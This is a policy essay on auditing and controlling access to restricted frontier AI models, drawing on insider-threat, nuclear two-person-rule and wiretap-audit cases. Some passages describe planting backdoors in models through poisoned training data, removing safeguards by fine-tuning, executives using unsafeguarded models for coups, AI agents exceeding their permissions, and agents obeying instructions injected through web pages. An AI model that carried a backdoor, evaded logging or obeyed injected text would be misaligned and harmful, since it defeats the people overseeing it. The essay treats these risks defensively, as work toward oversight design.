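OpenAI's Private Safety Processing instead limits what the company learns about each customer. It is meant for businesses with "zero data retention", meaning OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Until now, safety software for these customers has evaluated each interaction separately.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a new system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI's staff can't read the content unless the customer shares it, for example to appeal a suspension. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires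 OpenAI to report them.

This greatly reduces what OpenAI can learn. With sixteen categories and four levels of severity, for example, an alert would carry six bits of information, less than one typed character. But customers need evidence that nothing else gets out. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI's software can read text when the customer controls the keys, though OpenAI promised a technical paper for September. One possible method is for the customer to release the key only to a TEE that has passed attestation. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems with such systems. An update could let alerts carry more information, so somebody would have to check every new version.

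Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data entirely feasible but hard to verify. Gogia adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that customers now bear the burden of keeping evidence.

As with Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that is a problem if the customer is the wrongdoer. OpenAI can still close the account, but a regulator who later asks whether the closure was justified, or whether OpenAI ignored an earlier alert, will have little to examine.

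A version for restricted models could keep the small signal and put the evidence out of the customer's control. The software would log a cryptographic commitment to every request and alert, and store the texts for 30 days, encrypted under the auditor's key. The auditor would open the texts behind severe alerts and a random sample of the others. The operator could then also prove publicly that it reviewed every severe alert in the log within 24 hours.

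## Insiders who hold the keys or run the logs

Every control described so far depends on people with legitimate access to the operator's systems or to the keys. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

The standard defence is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommended it together with least privilege (giving people only the access their job needs) and extra caution with system administrators. In the running example, the person who sends a request shouldn't approve it, and the person who runs the log shouldn't be able to run the model.

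### Contractors, engineers, administrators and approvers

A contractor's account is usually meant for one job but may also open other systems, as happened with Mythos Preview. The contractor can't normally alter the log or the keys, so the remedy is fairly simple. The model should answer only requests that cite an authorisation in the contractor's own name, and the account should close when the job ends. Background checks help less than managers tend to think. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years.

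An engineer could change the software that checks authorisations so that it skips the log entry for one account. With attestation in place, outside key holders would refuse to unlock requests for the changed program until somebody had reviewed it. The engineer would then need the reviewer to miss the change or join in.

Engineers can also tamper with the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase. It cites research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An engineer might train an ordinary public model to write exploits when it sees such a phrase, then use it without authorisation. The log would show ordinary use, and the hash of the weights would match if the engineer tampered with the model before the hash was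 recorded. Defences include reviewing the training data and testing the finished model for hidden behaviour, but Banerjee and Aarne consider both underdeveloped.

A log administrator could delete entries, change them or show different versions to different readers. Witnesses outside the company can expose all three. Key holders protect against omitted entries by demanding an inclusion proof. Companies shouldn't assume that the people who guard a system are safer than its users. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

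An approver could take a bribe, do a friend a favour or give in to a threat. The log would be complete and unaltered, but it would contain a valid approval for a request that nobody should have approved. The bank's signature on A-117 limits what a corrupt approver can invent. Beyond that, the main protection is to require several approvers from different institutions.

### Three approvals out of five

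Suppose any three of five approvers can unlock the model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. That percentage is only an illustration. If the five are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

The first term is the probability that exactly three of the five approvers are corrupt, which can happen in ten ways. The other terms cover four and five corrupt approvers. The total probability is about 0.12 per cent, or one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single approver.

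Now suppose all five report to the same chief executive, who also has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and whose orders they would follow. A corrupt chief executive then guarantees a corrupt quorum, so the total chance of one rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00116, or about 5.1 per cent. The five approvers together give about as much protection as one independent approver would.

| Arrangement | Chance of a corrupt quorum |
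|---|---|
| Any three of five independent approvers | 0.12% |
| The same, but two of the five report to one person | 0.8% |
| The same, but three or more report to one person | 5.1% |
| Any three of ten independent approvers | 1.2% |

The last row shows that adding approvers without raising the threshold makes corruption easier, because a plotter has more people to choose from. Bunn and Sagan warn that extra guards don't automatically improve security either. Officials deployed more guards at Indira Gandhi's residence in 1984 after death threats, and one of the two bodyguards who assassinated her that October was a recent addition.

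Raising the threshold to four of five would cut the chance of a corrupt quorum to 0.003 per cent. But any two approvers could then block all use, and the chance that at least two are corrupt is 2.3 per cent.

Approvers with different bosses may still not be independent. They may live under the same government, or run software from the same supplier, in which case one malicious update could corrupt all five. An attacker will also look for the three who are easiest to compromise. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault took two managers. They kidnapped the families of two managers and blackmailed both into helping. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but he was acquitted. Requiring a second honest manager added no protection, because the same gang could threaten both. Approvers in different countries would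 be harder to coerce at the same time.

The calculation also leaves out honest approvers who all believe the same lie about a request's target.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US military applies a two-person rule to tasks that could lead to an unauthorised nuclear launch. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, a code first enables a Minuteman missile, and the two-person crew must then give a "launch vote". Normally, crews in two separate command posts must vote before a missile launches.

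The known failures involve people who stopped checking one another. In July 2008, three members of a missile crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while they had classified launch code devices, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2013, the Air Force punished four officers over two incidents in which one crew member slept while the command post's blast door was open. The rules allow one of the two crew members to sleep only if the door is shut; otherwise both must be awake and "capable of detecting an unauthorized act", according to CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*.

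One of the officers admitted breaking the rule a few times before without getting caught. In the other incident, a maintenance worker walked in, saw the deputy commander asleep and reported it. The deputy first denied it, then confessed and said her commander had encouraged her to lie. The two crew members therefore failed to check each other, partly because one outranked the other, and someone outside the pair exposed the violation.

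A larger failure came to light in 2014, when investigators found that 34 launch officers had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. By the end of the investigations, the Air Force had decertified 92 officers, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. All of them had been vetted, but people who train together and face the same pressures can pick up the same bad habits, so their failures are not independent.

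None of these incidents led to an unauthorised launch, and the Air Force said other safeguards had kept the missiles secure in 2013. The rule seems useful as one layer among several. For AI approvals, the incidents are a reason to avoid pairing a manager with a subordinate and to occasionally test approvers with requests they should refuse.

The rule also applies only to the people who carry out a launch order, not to the president, who alone can give one.

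### Chief executives and models without safeguards

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names senior executives as the most serious insider threat. Executives may already have permission to use models without safeguards, and if not, they can demand it on grounds of security or productivity. People who seize power have always needed helpers, any of whom could refuse or expose the plan, but an executive with millions of copies of a highly capable AI would need far fewer.

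The company's own use is also harder to check than a customer's. If the chief executive sends the 02:10 request, no security firm has its own copy of the text and no bank has to sign A-117. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover such uses, which outsiders cannot see. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose rules on which staff may use the most advanced internal models and for what, with one team to supervise this use and a separate board to oversee that team.

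Davidson and colleagues make three proposals for models without safeguards:

- Staff could reach them only through an interface that logs and monitors every use.
- Each use could need permission from several people.
- The company could avoid training such models. If it needed one for a particular evaluation, it could make it for that purpose and perhaps delete it afterwards.

The first two measures protect against a chief executive only if some of the people who run the log or give permission work outside the company. According to the paper, reviewing logs afterwards helps mainly when a plotter needs many harmful responses.

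Not training the model is the strongest of the three, because nobody can misuse a model that doesn't exist. But a restricted cyber programme can't take that option, because its purpose is to give approved users a model with looser safeguards. Anyone with the weights of an ordinary model may also be able to remove its safeguards through further training, which researchers do routinely. The paper suggests logging all such training and testing the resulting models, but says the problem needs more research.

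A leader who wants to seize power could first remove the controls, and Davidson and colleagues accept that many controls could be lost this way. But they argue that a leader can't remove some of them alone, such as government oversight or technically enforced terms of service. Removing others would deprive other powerful people of information or influence, so those people might resist. Controls that take little of researchers' time are also harder to abolish on the pretext of efficiency. Finally, many leaders might never plan a coup but would take an easy opportunity, so removing the opportunity could prevent most attempts.

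The last reply is persuasive about opportunists but offers little against a determined leader. The best available protection there is to make any removal of the controls visible. With outside key holders and witnesses, an executive who switches off the log must either persuade them to accept new software or stop using the attested system. Both would alert somebody outside the company, though that person would still need the power to act.

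An internal audit team could look for such changes. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a team that reports to the board instead of management and tests logging, access controls and the rules for overriding safeguards. They suggest that an internal head of audit could work with outside specialists. They also cite a concern about whether auditors can stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If the founder effectively chooses the board, reporting to it gives the auditors little protection.

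### Staff who report misuse

Staff may be the only people who can reveal an unlogged copy of the model, so they need a safe way to report it. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. California's AI law already forbids large developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, but it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. That may exclude a log administrator.

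Reports also have to reach someone who will act. Major Nidal Hasan openly justified suicide bombing to colleagues for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing an officer was slow and difficult, and that each base kept its own detailed files on an officer and destroyed them when he moved. All of Hasan's formal evaluations were positive. An AI company could make the same mistake if each manager kept concerns about an employee in a private file.

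Harsh punishment for small errors can also discourage reporting. Chatham House describes how it can create a culture of fear in nuclear forces, in which staff stay silent and commanders cover up incidents. An approver who accidentally signs the wrong request should be able to report it that night without losing their job.

### Officials and small access programmes

A government official could order the authoriser to approve an agency's request and keep the approval secret. The agency could also avoid the operator's log by running the model on its own classified computers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require the company to keep no data. It proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and that the law treat these logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious use to a court or congressional committee,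 and national security staff would be free to take concerns to Congress.

The agency would still write its own log under this proposal. If a body outside the executive branch acted as a witness, the agency couldn't secretly rewrite its records after Congress started asking questions, though it could still leave entries out.

US officials have also begun to influence which companies get access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. This access is subject to protections that cover insider risk, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers and officials would then choose "trusted partners" for early access. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July,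 the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

Critics argue that such programmes concentrate power in the people who choose the members. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long early access can last. A small group could therefore keep a model to itself indefinitely, which would benefit the White House and the leading companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the rules for reviewing models were secret and that the preview largely excluded open-source developers. The administration still hadn't published the rules by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s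 New De Facto AI*, listed what remained unclear.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Countries can also be excluded. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) noted in June that the Mythos programme had no African members and that no African government could change this. It also predicted that similar models would spread within six to twelve months and that attackers would benefit before poorly funded defenders.

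There is still a serious case for restriction. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the most capable systems should be available only through access that providers can log and revoke, so that each use can be traced to an accountable party. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving strong cyber capabilities first to people who secure critical systems, while several parties monitor them. Its main concern is a capability that only one actor has. Security agencies may have less public-spirited reasons for restriction. Leicht suggests in *cut off* that they might want to know which flaws a new model can find so that they can exploit those flaws before anyone repairs them.

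A small programme probably reduces the number of people who could misuse or steal a model, but it makes the choice of members more important. A log of use can't show whether that choice was fair. In the election example, the favoured party could obey every condition of its access, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. The authoriser should therefore publish its criteria and log a commitment to every application, including those it refuses, with the reason for each decision. An auditor from another institution could then compare similar applicants and ask why the authoriser accepted one and refused the other.

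### AI agents as callers

The analyst may have been asleep at 02:10. Suppose she told an AI agent to test the bank overnight, and it passed part of the work to a second agent, which sent the request. If both agents use her login, the log records the request under her name, even though she never saw it. If the log identifies only the second agent, the auditor can tell which program sent the request but not who is responsible for it.

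The entry should identify everyone in the chain, and signed delegation makes this possible. Each party has its own key and signs a statement that passes on some of its authority, never more than it has:

| Signed by | Given to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | Security firm | The bank's systems, until 31 March |
| Security firm | Analyst | The bank's login servers, until 31 March |
| Analyst | First agent | One login server, until 06:00 on 12 March, at most 200 requests |
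| First agent | Second agent | The same server, until 03:00, at most 20 requests, no further delegation |

The second agent signs the request with its own key and attaches all four statements. Before the model answers, the operator's software checks every signature, confirms that no statement has expired or grants more than the one before it, and counts the requests. If the authoriser revokes A-117, the whole chain immediately becomes invalid. The log stores a commitment to the chain, so an auditor can later establish that the second agent acted, that the first agent gave it the task and that the analyst is the person to question.

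AI agents exceeded their permissions in a series of incidents in 2026, so nobody should rely on an agent to respect such limits by itself. The checks have to run in software that the agent can't change.

Even when the chain is valid, whoever controls the computer that stores an agent's key can sign as the agent. Short-lived keys that stay inside a TEE would reduce this risk. An agent could also follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page while staying within its limits, for example by writing an unnecessary exploit for a server it is authorized to target. The chain would lead to the analyst, whose only mistake might have been choosing a careless agent. To tell whether the analyst or the web page prompted the exploit, the auditor would need the agent's instructions and the pages it had read.

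If agents also approve requests, the quorum can lose its independence again. Five agents running the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a request that fools one may fool them all. Two agents that work for the same person aren't independent either, so their approvals should count as one. Davidson and colleagues recommend that separate human teams control different stages of AI development even after AI can do all the work. People can also refuse an order, as several South Korean commanders did during the 2024 constitutional crisis.

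## Lessons from auditing lawful interception

Phone companies and police forces have dealt with most of these insider problems for decades. Lawful interception gives government agencies legally authorized access to communications through functions built into the network. It is the longest-running example of a dangerous capability that stays available while the law restricts its use.

### From court order to tapped phone

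A US law of 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires phone companies to build interception into their networks, and many other countries have similar rules. A typical wiretap takes four steps:

1. An investigator asks a judge for an order against a particular phone number for a limited time.
2. The investigator takes the order to the phone company, where staff enter the number in a management program.
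3. The program tells the switch, the computer that connects calls, to tap that number.
4. Whenever somebody uses the phone, the switch copies the conversation into a second stream of data and sends it to a line at the agency.

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes Ericsson equipment on which this procedure produces two lists. The management program lists the taps that staff have requested, and the switch lists the taps that are running. An auditor can compare the lists to find running taps without a matching request, which are probably unauthorised. The agency and the court also have copies of the order, so the phone company can't easily invent a request. An auditor does the same kind of check when comparing authorisation records such as A-117 with logged invocations.

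### The Vodafone Greece taps

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed hidden software in three of Vodafone Greece's switches. The software used the switches' built-in interception function to tap about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several ministers and an employee of the US embassy. The switches sent copies of the calls to mobile phones that the intruders had registered.

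A software upgrade in early 2003 put Ericsson's tapping code in Vodafone's switches. Vodafone hadn't bought the optional program for managing and auditing taps, so it had no list of requested taps to compare with the running ones. It ordered the program in October 2005, seven months after the discovery.

Buying it earlier wouldn't necessarily have exposed the taps. The intruders kept the tapped numbers in their own area of the switch's memory, outside its official list, so comparing the two official lists would have found nothing. They altered 29 blocks of the switch's software. Some changes hid the relevant programs from technicians who listed the switch's running programs. Another let the intruders turn off the switch's log, and the alarm that should have reported this, by typing a harmless command followed by six spaces.

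The taps were discovered by accident after the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and the update blocked some text messages. The switch generated an error report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson found the tapped numbers in the switch's memory dumps, periodic copies of all its programs and data, which technicians normally use for repairs. Older dumps let investigators establish when the taps had been running and who had called whom. The intruders had controlled what the live switch displayed to its technicians, but they had not removed the evidence from these copies.

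Other records were gone by the time investigators needed them:

- The switches' transaction logs might have recorded the installation. Vodafone kept them for only five days, because billing data needed the disk space.
- In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the switches. The upgrade wiped their access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy.
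- Vodafone destroyed the visitor books for one site when their six-month retention period ended. The last person to use the switch before the text messages failed had been carrying a visitor's badge.

One tapped switch stood on the campus of Intracom, a company that wrote software for Ericsson, and visitors also had to sign in at Intracom's gate. That second visitor log survived, but it didn't list Intracom's own staff. A backup record is much less useful if it leaves out the people who could most easily tamper with the system.

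Vodafone disabled the hidden software on 7 March 2005, before police could trace the phones receiving the calls. The Greek privacy regulator fined the company €76 million the following year. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible, but in 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official.

Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer that runs its own software. They also point out that an analyst looking for patterns in Vodafone's existing call records might have noticed certain unknown phones receiving calls whenever certain officials were on the line. But the company used such analysis for marketing, not security. An AI operator's bills and records of processor time could similarly reveal the unlogged request at 02:40.

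### A log for every wiretap

Bates, Butler and colleagues observe in *Accountable Wiretapping* (2012) that engineers often designed CALEA systems assuming that wiretap operators are trustworthy. Rebuilding the phone network to remove this assumption would be very expensive, so they propose adding an encrypted, tamper-evident log of wiretap events to the existing systems. An auditor could check this log against court orders. The researchers conservatively estimate that three ordinary PCs could keep the log for all the CALEA wiretaps running in the United States.

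The log could also help settle disputes about lawful taps. Bates and colleagues give the example of former Illinois governor Rod Blagojevich, who asked a court to exclude wiretap recordings from his trial. Agents have to stop recording when a conversation is irrelevant, and his lawyers argued that the agents had left misleading gaps in most of the calls. A reliable record of each start and stop would give both sides the same facts.

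Such a log would expose an employee who used the normal program to add a tap that no court had ordered. It would probably not have recorded the Greek intruders' taps, because they started them without the program and could turn off the switch's own logging. Frankle and colleagues' ledger for sealed orders has a similar limit, because somebody has to post each entry.

### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into several large phone companies. That November the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

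Officials have been less clear about the interception systems themselves. In December 2024, a senior FBI official told reporters that these systems were one of several targets in a campaign with "much broader" aims, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). A month later, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted that the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or which systems they had targeted. By April, Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the hackers had breached at least nine US companies and had access to their wiretap request systems over about two years. These statements are good evidence that the hackers pursued interception systems and took related records,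 but they don't establish that the hackers used the systems to start their own taps.

The campaign also reached well beyond the United States. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and partner agencies from several countries published joint advice on activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon's, based on investigations in multiple countries.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned and received in June 2022, which identified "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, who had pushed for its release, argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right. One weakness in the report was an old signalling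 protocol. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used it to get in, although one of them said it had helped with early reconnaissance.

Regulation has since loosened. The Federal Communications Commission adopted safeguards in response to the Salt Typhoon hacks and then withdrew them. In September, two senators from different parties proposed voluntary standards with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

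Hackers have also reached the agency's side of the system. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in an unclassified system that stores records of whom its surveillance targets call and who calls them. The breach exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The FBI classed it as a "major incident" and said the intruders had got in through a third party. A notice to Congress said they had used the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Press reports describe China as the suspected culprit, but its involvement is unconfirmed.

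A list of wiretapped phone numbers is valuable even without any recordings. A foreign spy agency could use it to see which of its contacts to drop and which are probably safe. The authorisation records for a restricted cyber model would be just as useful to a criminal, who could learn from record A-117 alone which bank is looking for flaws and until when.

### FBI searches under Section 702

The Greek intruders had no right to use the interception function. Experience with Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is more relevant to approved AI users, because it concerns how authorised staff use what they can already access.

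Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. FBI staff can search the part of the collection that the FBI receives, including by an American's name or phone number. They don't need a warrant, but each search must have a foreign intelligence purpose, rest on specific facts and be no broader than necessary.

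For years, many searches failed this test. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the programme's rules, reported more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion that the government released a year later. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes some cases from 2020 and 2021. In one batch, FBI staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also searched for members of Congress, people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and people suspected of involvement in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

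Malice explains little of this. Some staff misunderstood the test. Others didn't know they were searching Section 702 data at all, because the software included it unless they opted out. The FBI had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a threat. The government made a series of changes, most of them to software and approvals:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The software included Section 702 data by default | From mid-2021, users had to opt in |
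| One decision could start thousands of searches | From June 2021, an FBI lawyer had to approve batches of 100 or more |
| Users could pick a reason from a menu | From autumn 2021, they had to write down the specific facts before seeing results about an American |
| Staff could search for politicians without senior approval | From March 2022, the deputy director had to approve such searches |
| Staff could search for most Americans without approval | From April 2024, a supervisor or lawyer had to approve every search, and the Justice Department had to audit each one within 180 days |

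The court had asked for a written statement of facts, but the FBI's software let people satisfy the requirement by clicking a reason in a menu. The judge doubted that this achieved much. A "purpose" field in an AI log could easily be reduced to the same kind of menu.

In May 2023 the FBI announced that an internal audit had found 96 per cent of searches compliant, up 14 points from an audit before the early changes, HSToday reported. At that rate, nearly 4,800 of the 119,383 searches about Americans in the official count for 2022 would still be improper.

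The number of searches then fell steeply. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that the intelligence director's annual report described the 34 per cent rise in 2025 as "slightly increased". Totals also depend on how officials count. An older method, which counted repeated searches for the same term, gave about 204,000 for 2022. An AI operator should therefore publish its counting rule with its totals.

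### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's October 2025 review covers the year after the 2024 law. It found that the FBI had made all the required changes and no longer seemed to be running improper searches on a wide scale. Most remaining violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. The review names several changes as particularly effective, but they overlapped, so the figures can't show how much each one contributed.

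Running fewer searches may also be harmful. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they were very concerned that staff were no longer running searches they should run, and might miss a threat. The review didn't try to establish why searches had declined. A security firm might similarly stop using a restricted AI model if each request took half a day to approve, and the flaws the firm would have found with it would stay unrepaired.

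The review's favourable findings also depend on audits by Justice Department lawyers, because the inspector general's staff did not judge individual searches themselves. The lawyers audit every search that the FBI labels as being about an American, but not all the others. In 2021 they found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, and in over 90 per cent of these, FBI staff had failed to mark an American as an American. Searches mislabelled in this way don't get the extra protections or the full audit.

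Some searches may not appear in the records at all, which is the completeness problem again. The review describes a filtering tool in the FBI's main search system that generated searches the FBI did not track. Judges have also suspected gaps. When the government reported that over three months the FBI had run no searches about Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, the court replied that this "strains credulity". The judge couldn't see any missing entries but knew enough about the FBI's work to doubt the figure.

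The FBI's own audit office had problems too, including more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told its staff that the office would become part of another division and lose its assistant director, who resigned in April. Dan Bongino, who as deputy director had to approve the most sensitive searches, declined a voluntary interview with the inspector general, who decided not to compel him because he had held the job for only a few weeks of the period under review. Still, an auditor of AI access should have the power to compel interviews with senior people, because a company could refuse them for worse reasons.

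Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The court approves it for a year at a time, most recently in March. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explained that the law lets an approval run its full term, so companies still have to hand over data. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can go on until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. More than 25 civil society groups want Congress to require a warrant for searches about Americans before it renews the law. Congress had not decided by early December.

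### NSA staff and British errors

Some staff deliberately misuse interception for personal reasons. In September 2013 George Ellard, then inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Senator Charles Grassley about twelve confirmed cases of intentional misuse since 2003. Most involved staff spying on partners, former partners or people they had met socially.

The cases surfaced in different ways. On his first day with access, one member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and an audit caught him four days later. Another employee listened to the calls of several foreign women between 1998 and 2003. The NSA found out only because a woman he was involved with told a colleague that she thought he was listening to her calls. Several others confessed, some during lie detector tests.

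Routine audits can catch an amateur quickly, but the NSA also relied on confessions and on a victim who happened to work for the government. The twelve known cases are a minimum, since nobody knows how many people neither confessed nor aroused suspicion. The NSA was also slow to build software to block improper searches before they ran. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* reports that the agency's inspector general later found that a system for preventing improper searches for Americans was still unfinished.

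Britain publishes counts of ordinary mistakes. Its interception commissioner recorded 1,199 errors in 2015 in official requests for communications data, such as who called whom and who was using an internet address. Public bodies obtained about 761,000 items of data that year, or roughly 635 for every error. The count for 2016 was 1,101, and the new Investigatory Powers Commissioner took over the work in 2017. Most errors were minor, but a few led police to search the home of an innocent family or arrest the wrong person after someone mistyped an internet address or a time.

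These counts come with a total, so readers can calculate a rate. But they rely heavily on organisations to report themselves, which can take years. In 2019 the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, criticised the security service MI5 for how it had stored and deleted data obtained under warrants. MI5 staff had known about the problem long before they told him. British law also requires the commissioner to inform anyone harmed by a serious error if doing so is in the public interest. An AI operator could similarly promise to inform anyone whose systems a misused model had attacked.

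### Built-in access as a target

Some security experts think the best lesson from interception is not to build it into systems. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports that Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin saw the Greek case as evidence that interception functions become attractive targets. Eight years later, the two joined thirteen others in writing *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), at a time when governments wanted technology companies to guarantee them access to encrypted data.

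The paper makes three main technical objections. Companies would have to give up good practices, such as deleting keys as soon as they are no longer needed. The extra access would make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Whoever stored the keys would also become a target, because one theft could expose everybody's data. There is also a political difficulty, since a company that builds access for one government will find it hard to refuse others.

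The Salt Typhoon hacks have strengthened this argument. The hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance from companies that had to be able to carry it out.

In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford argue that cryptographic protocols, together with sound policy and the rule of law, can give ordinary users much more privacy than they have now without hindering lawful surveillance. For example, police who suspect that one gang robbed three banks may want to know which phones were near all three. Phone companies usually hand over the records of every phone near each bank. With a suitable protocol, police would learn only which phones appear in all three sets of records.

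This reply is convincing for records that phone companies already keep, because the police see less and no new way in is added. It doesn't answer the objection to breaking encryption, which is that doing so creates a new way in. Green and colleagues designed abuse-resistant systems to control such access, but they don't recommend using them.

A restricted AI model falls between these cases. The operator can already run the model and usually read the requests, so logging authorised use doesn't create a new way to reach the model, though the log's sensitive records and keys must be protected. The objection would apply in full to a law that gave officials a permanent way to read customers' requests.

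### Design requirements for AI access

| What happened | What restricted AI would need |
|---|---|
| Vodafone's switches could tap phones before the company could audit taps | Keep the model switched off until the log and the list of authorisations both work |
| The Greek switches hid the taps from technicians | Take at least one record from a machine that the model's administrators can't change |
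| Vodafone lost logs through short retention, an upgrade and routine destruction | Keep commitments permanently, and stop all deletion once anyone suspects misuse |
| Hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance | Encrypt authorisations and requests, and store their keys elsewhere |
| FBI software included sensitive data by default | Make users select the restricted model for each task |
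| FBI staff picked reasons from a menu | Require specific facts, such as the target and who consented to the test |
| One batch could contain thousands of improper searches | Limit the number of requests per approval, especially for AI agents |
| FBI staff mislabelled searches, and one tool's searches went untracked | Have software label requests, and audit a sample of those it labels harmless |
| Collection continued after Section 702 expired | Decide in advance whether existing authorisations end when the law behind them does |
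| An NSA employee listened to women's calls for years | Audit the operator's own staff within days, and give outsiders somewhere to complain |
| British errors led to wrongful arrests | Publish errors alongside total use, and inform the people harmed |

The FBI's experience suggests starting with defaults and approvals, which require no new cryptography. These measures work against carelessness and misunderstanding, which caused most of the FBI's violations. They would not have hindered the Greek intruders, who never used the approved software.

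### Where the comparison fails

An operator of a restricted model would have far more to audit than the Justice Department, which had to review 7,413 searches about Americans in 2025, or about 20 a day. A restricted model with 5,000 requests a day would produce nearly 250 times as many. At ten minutes per request, the operator would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. Software would have to do most of the reviewing, and a mistake in that software could affect thousands of decisions before anyone noticed. An AI agent can also send hundreds of different requests in a night under one authorisation, whereas a court order for a phone tap covers a single tap that runs for weeks.

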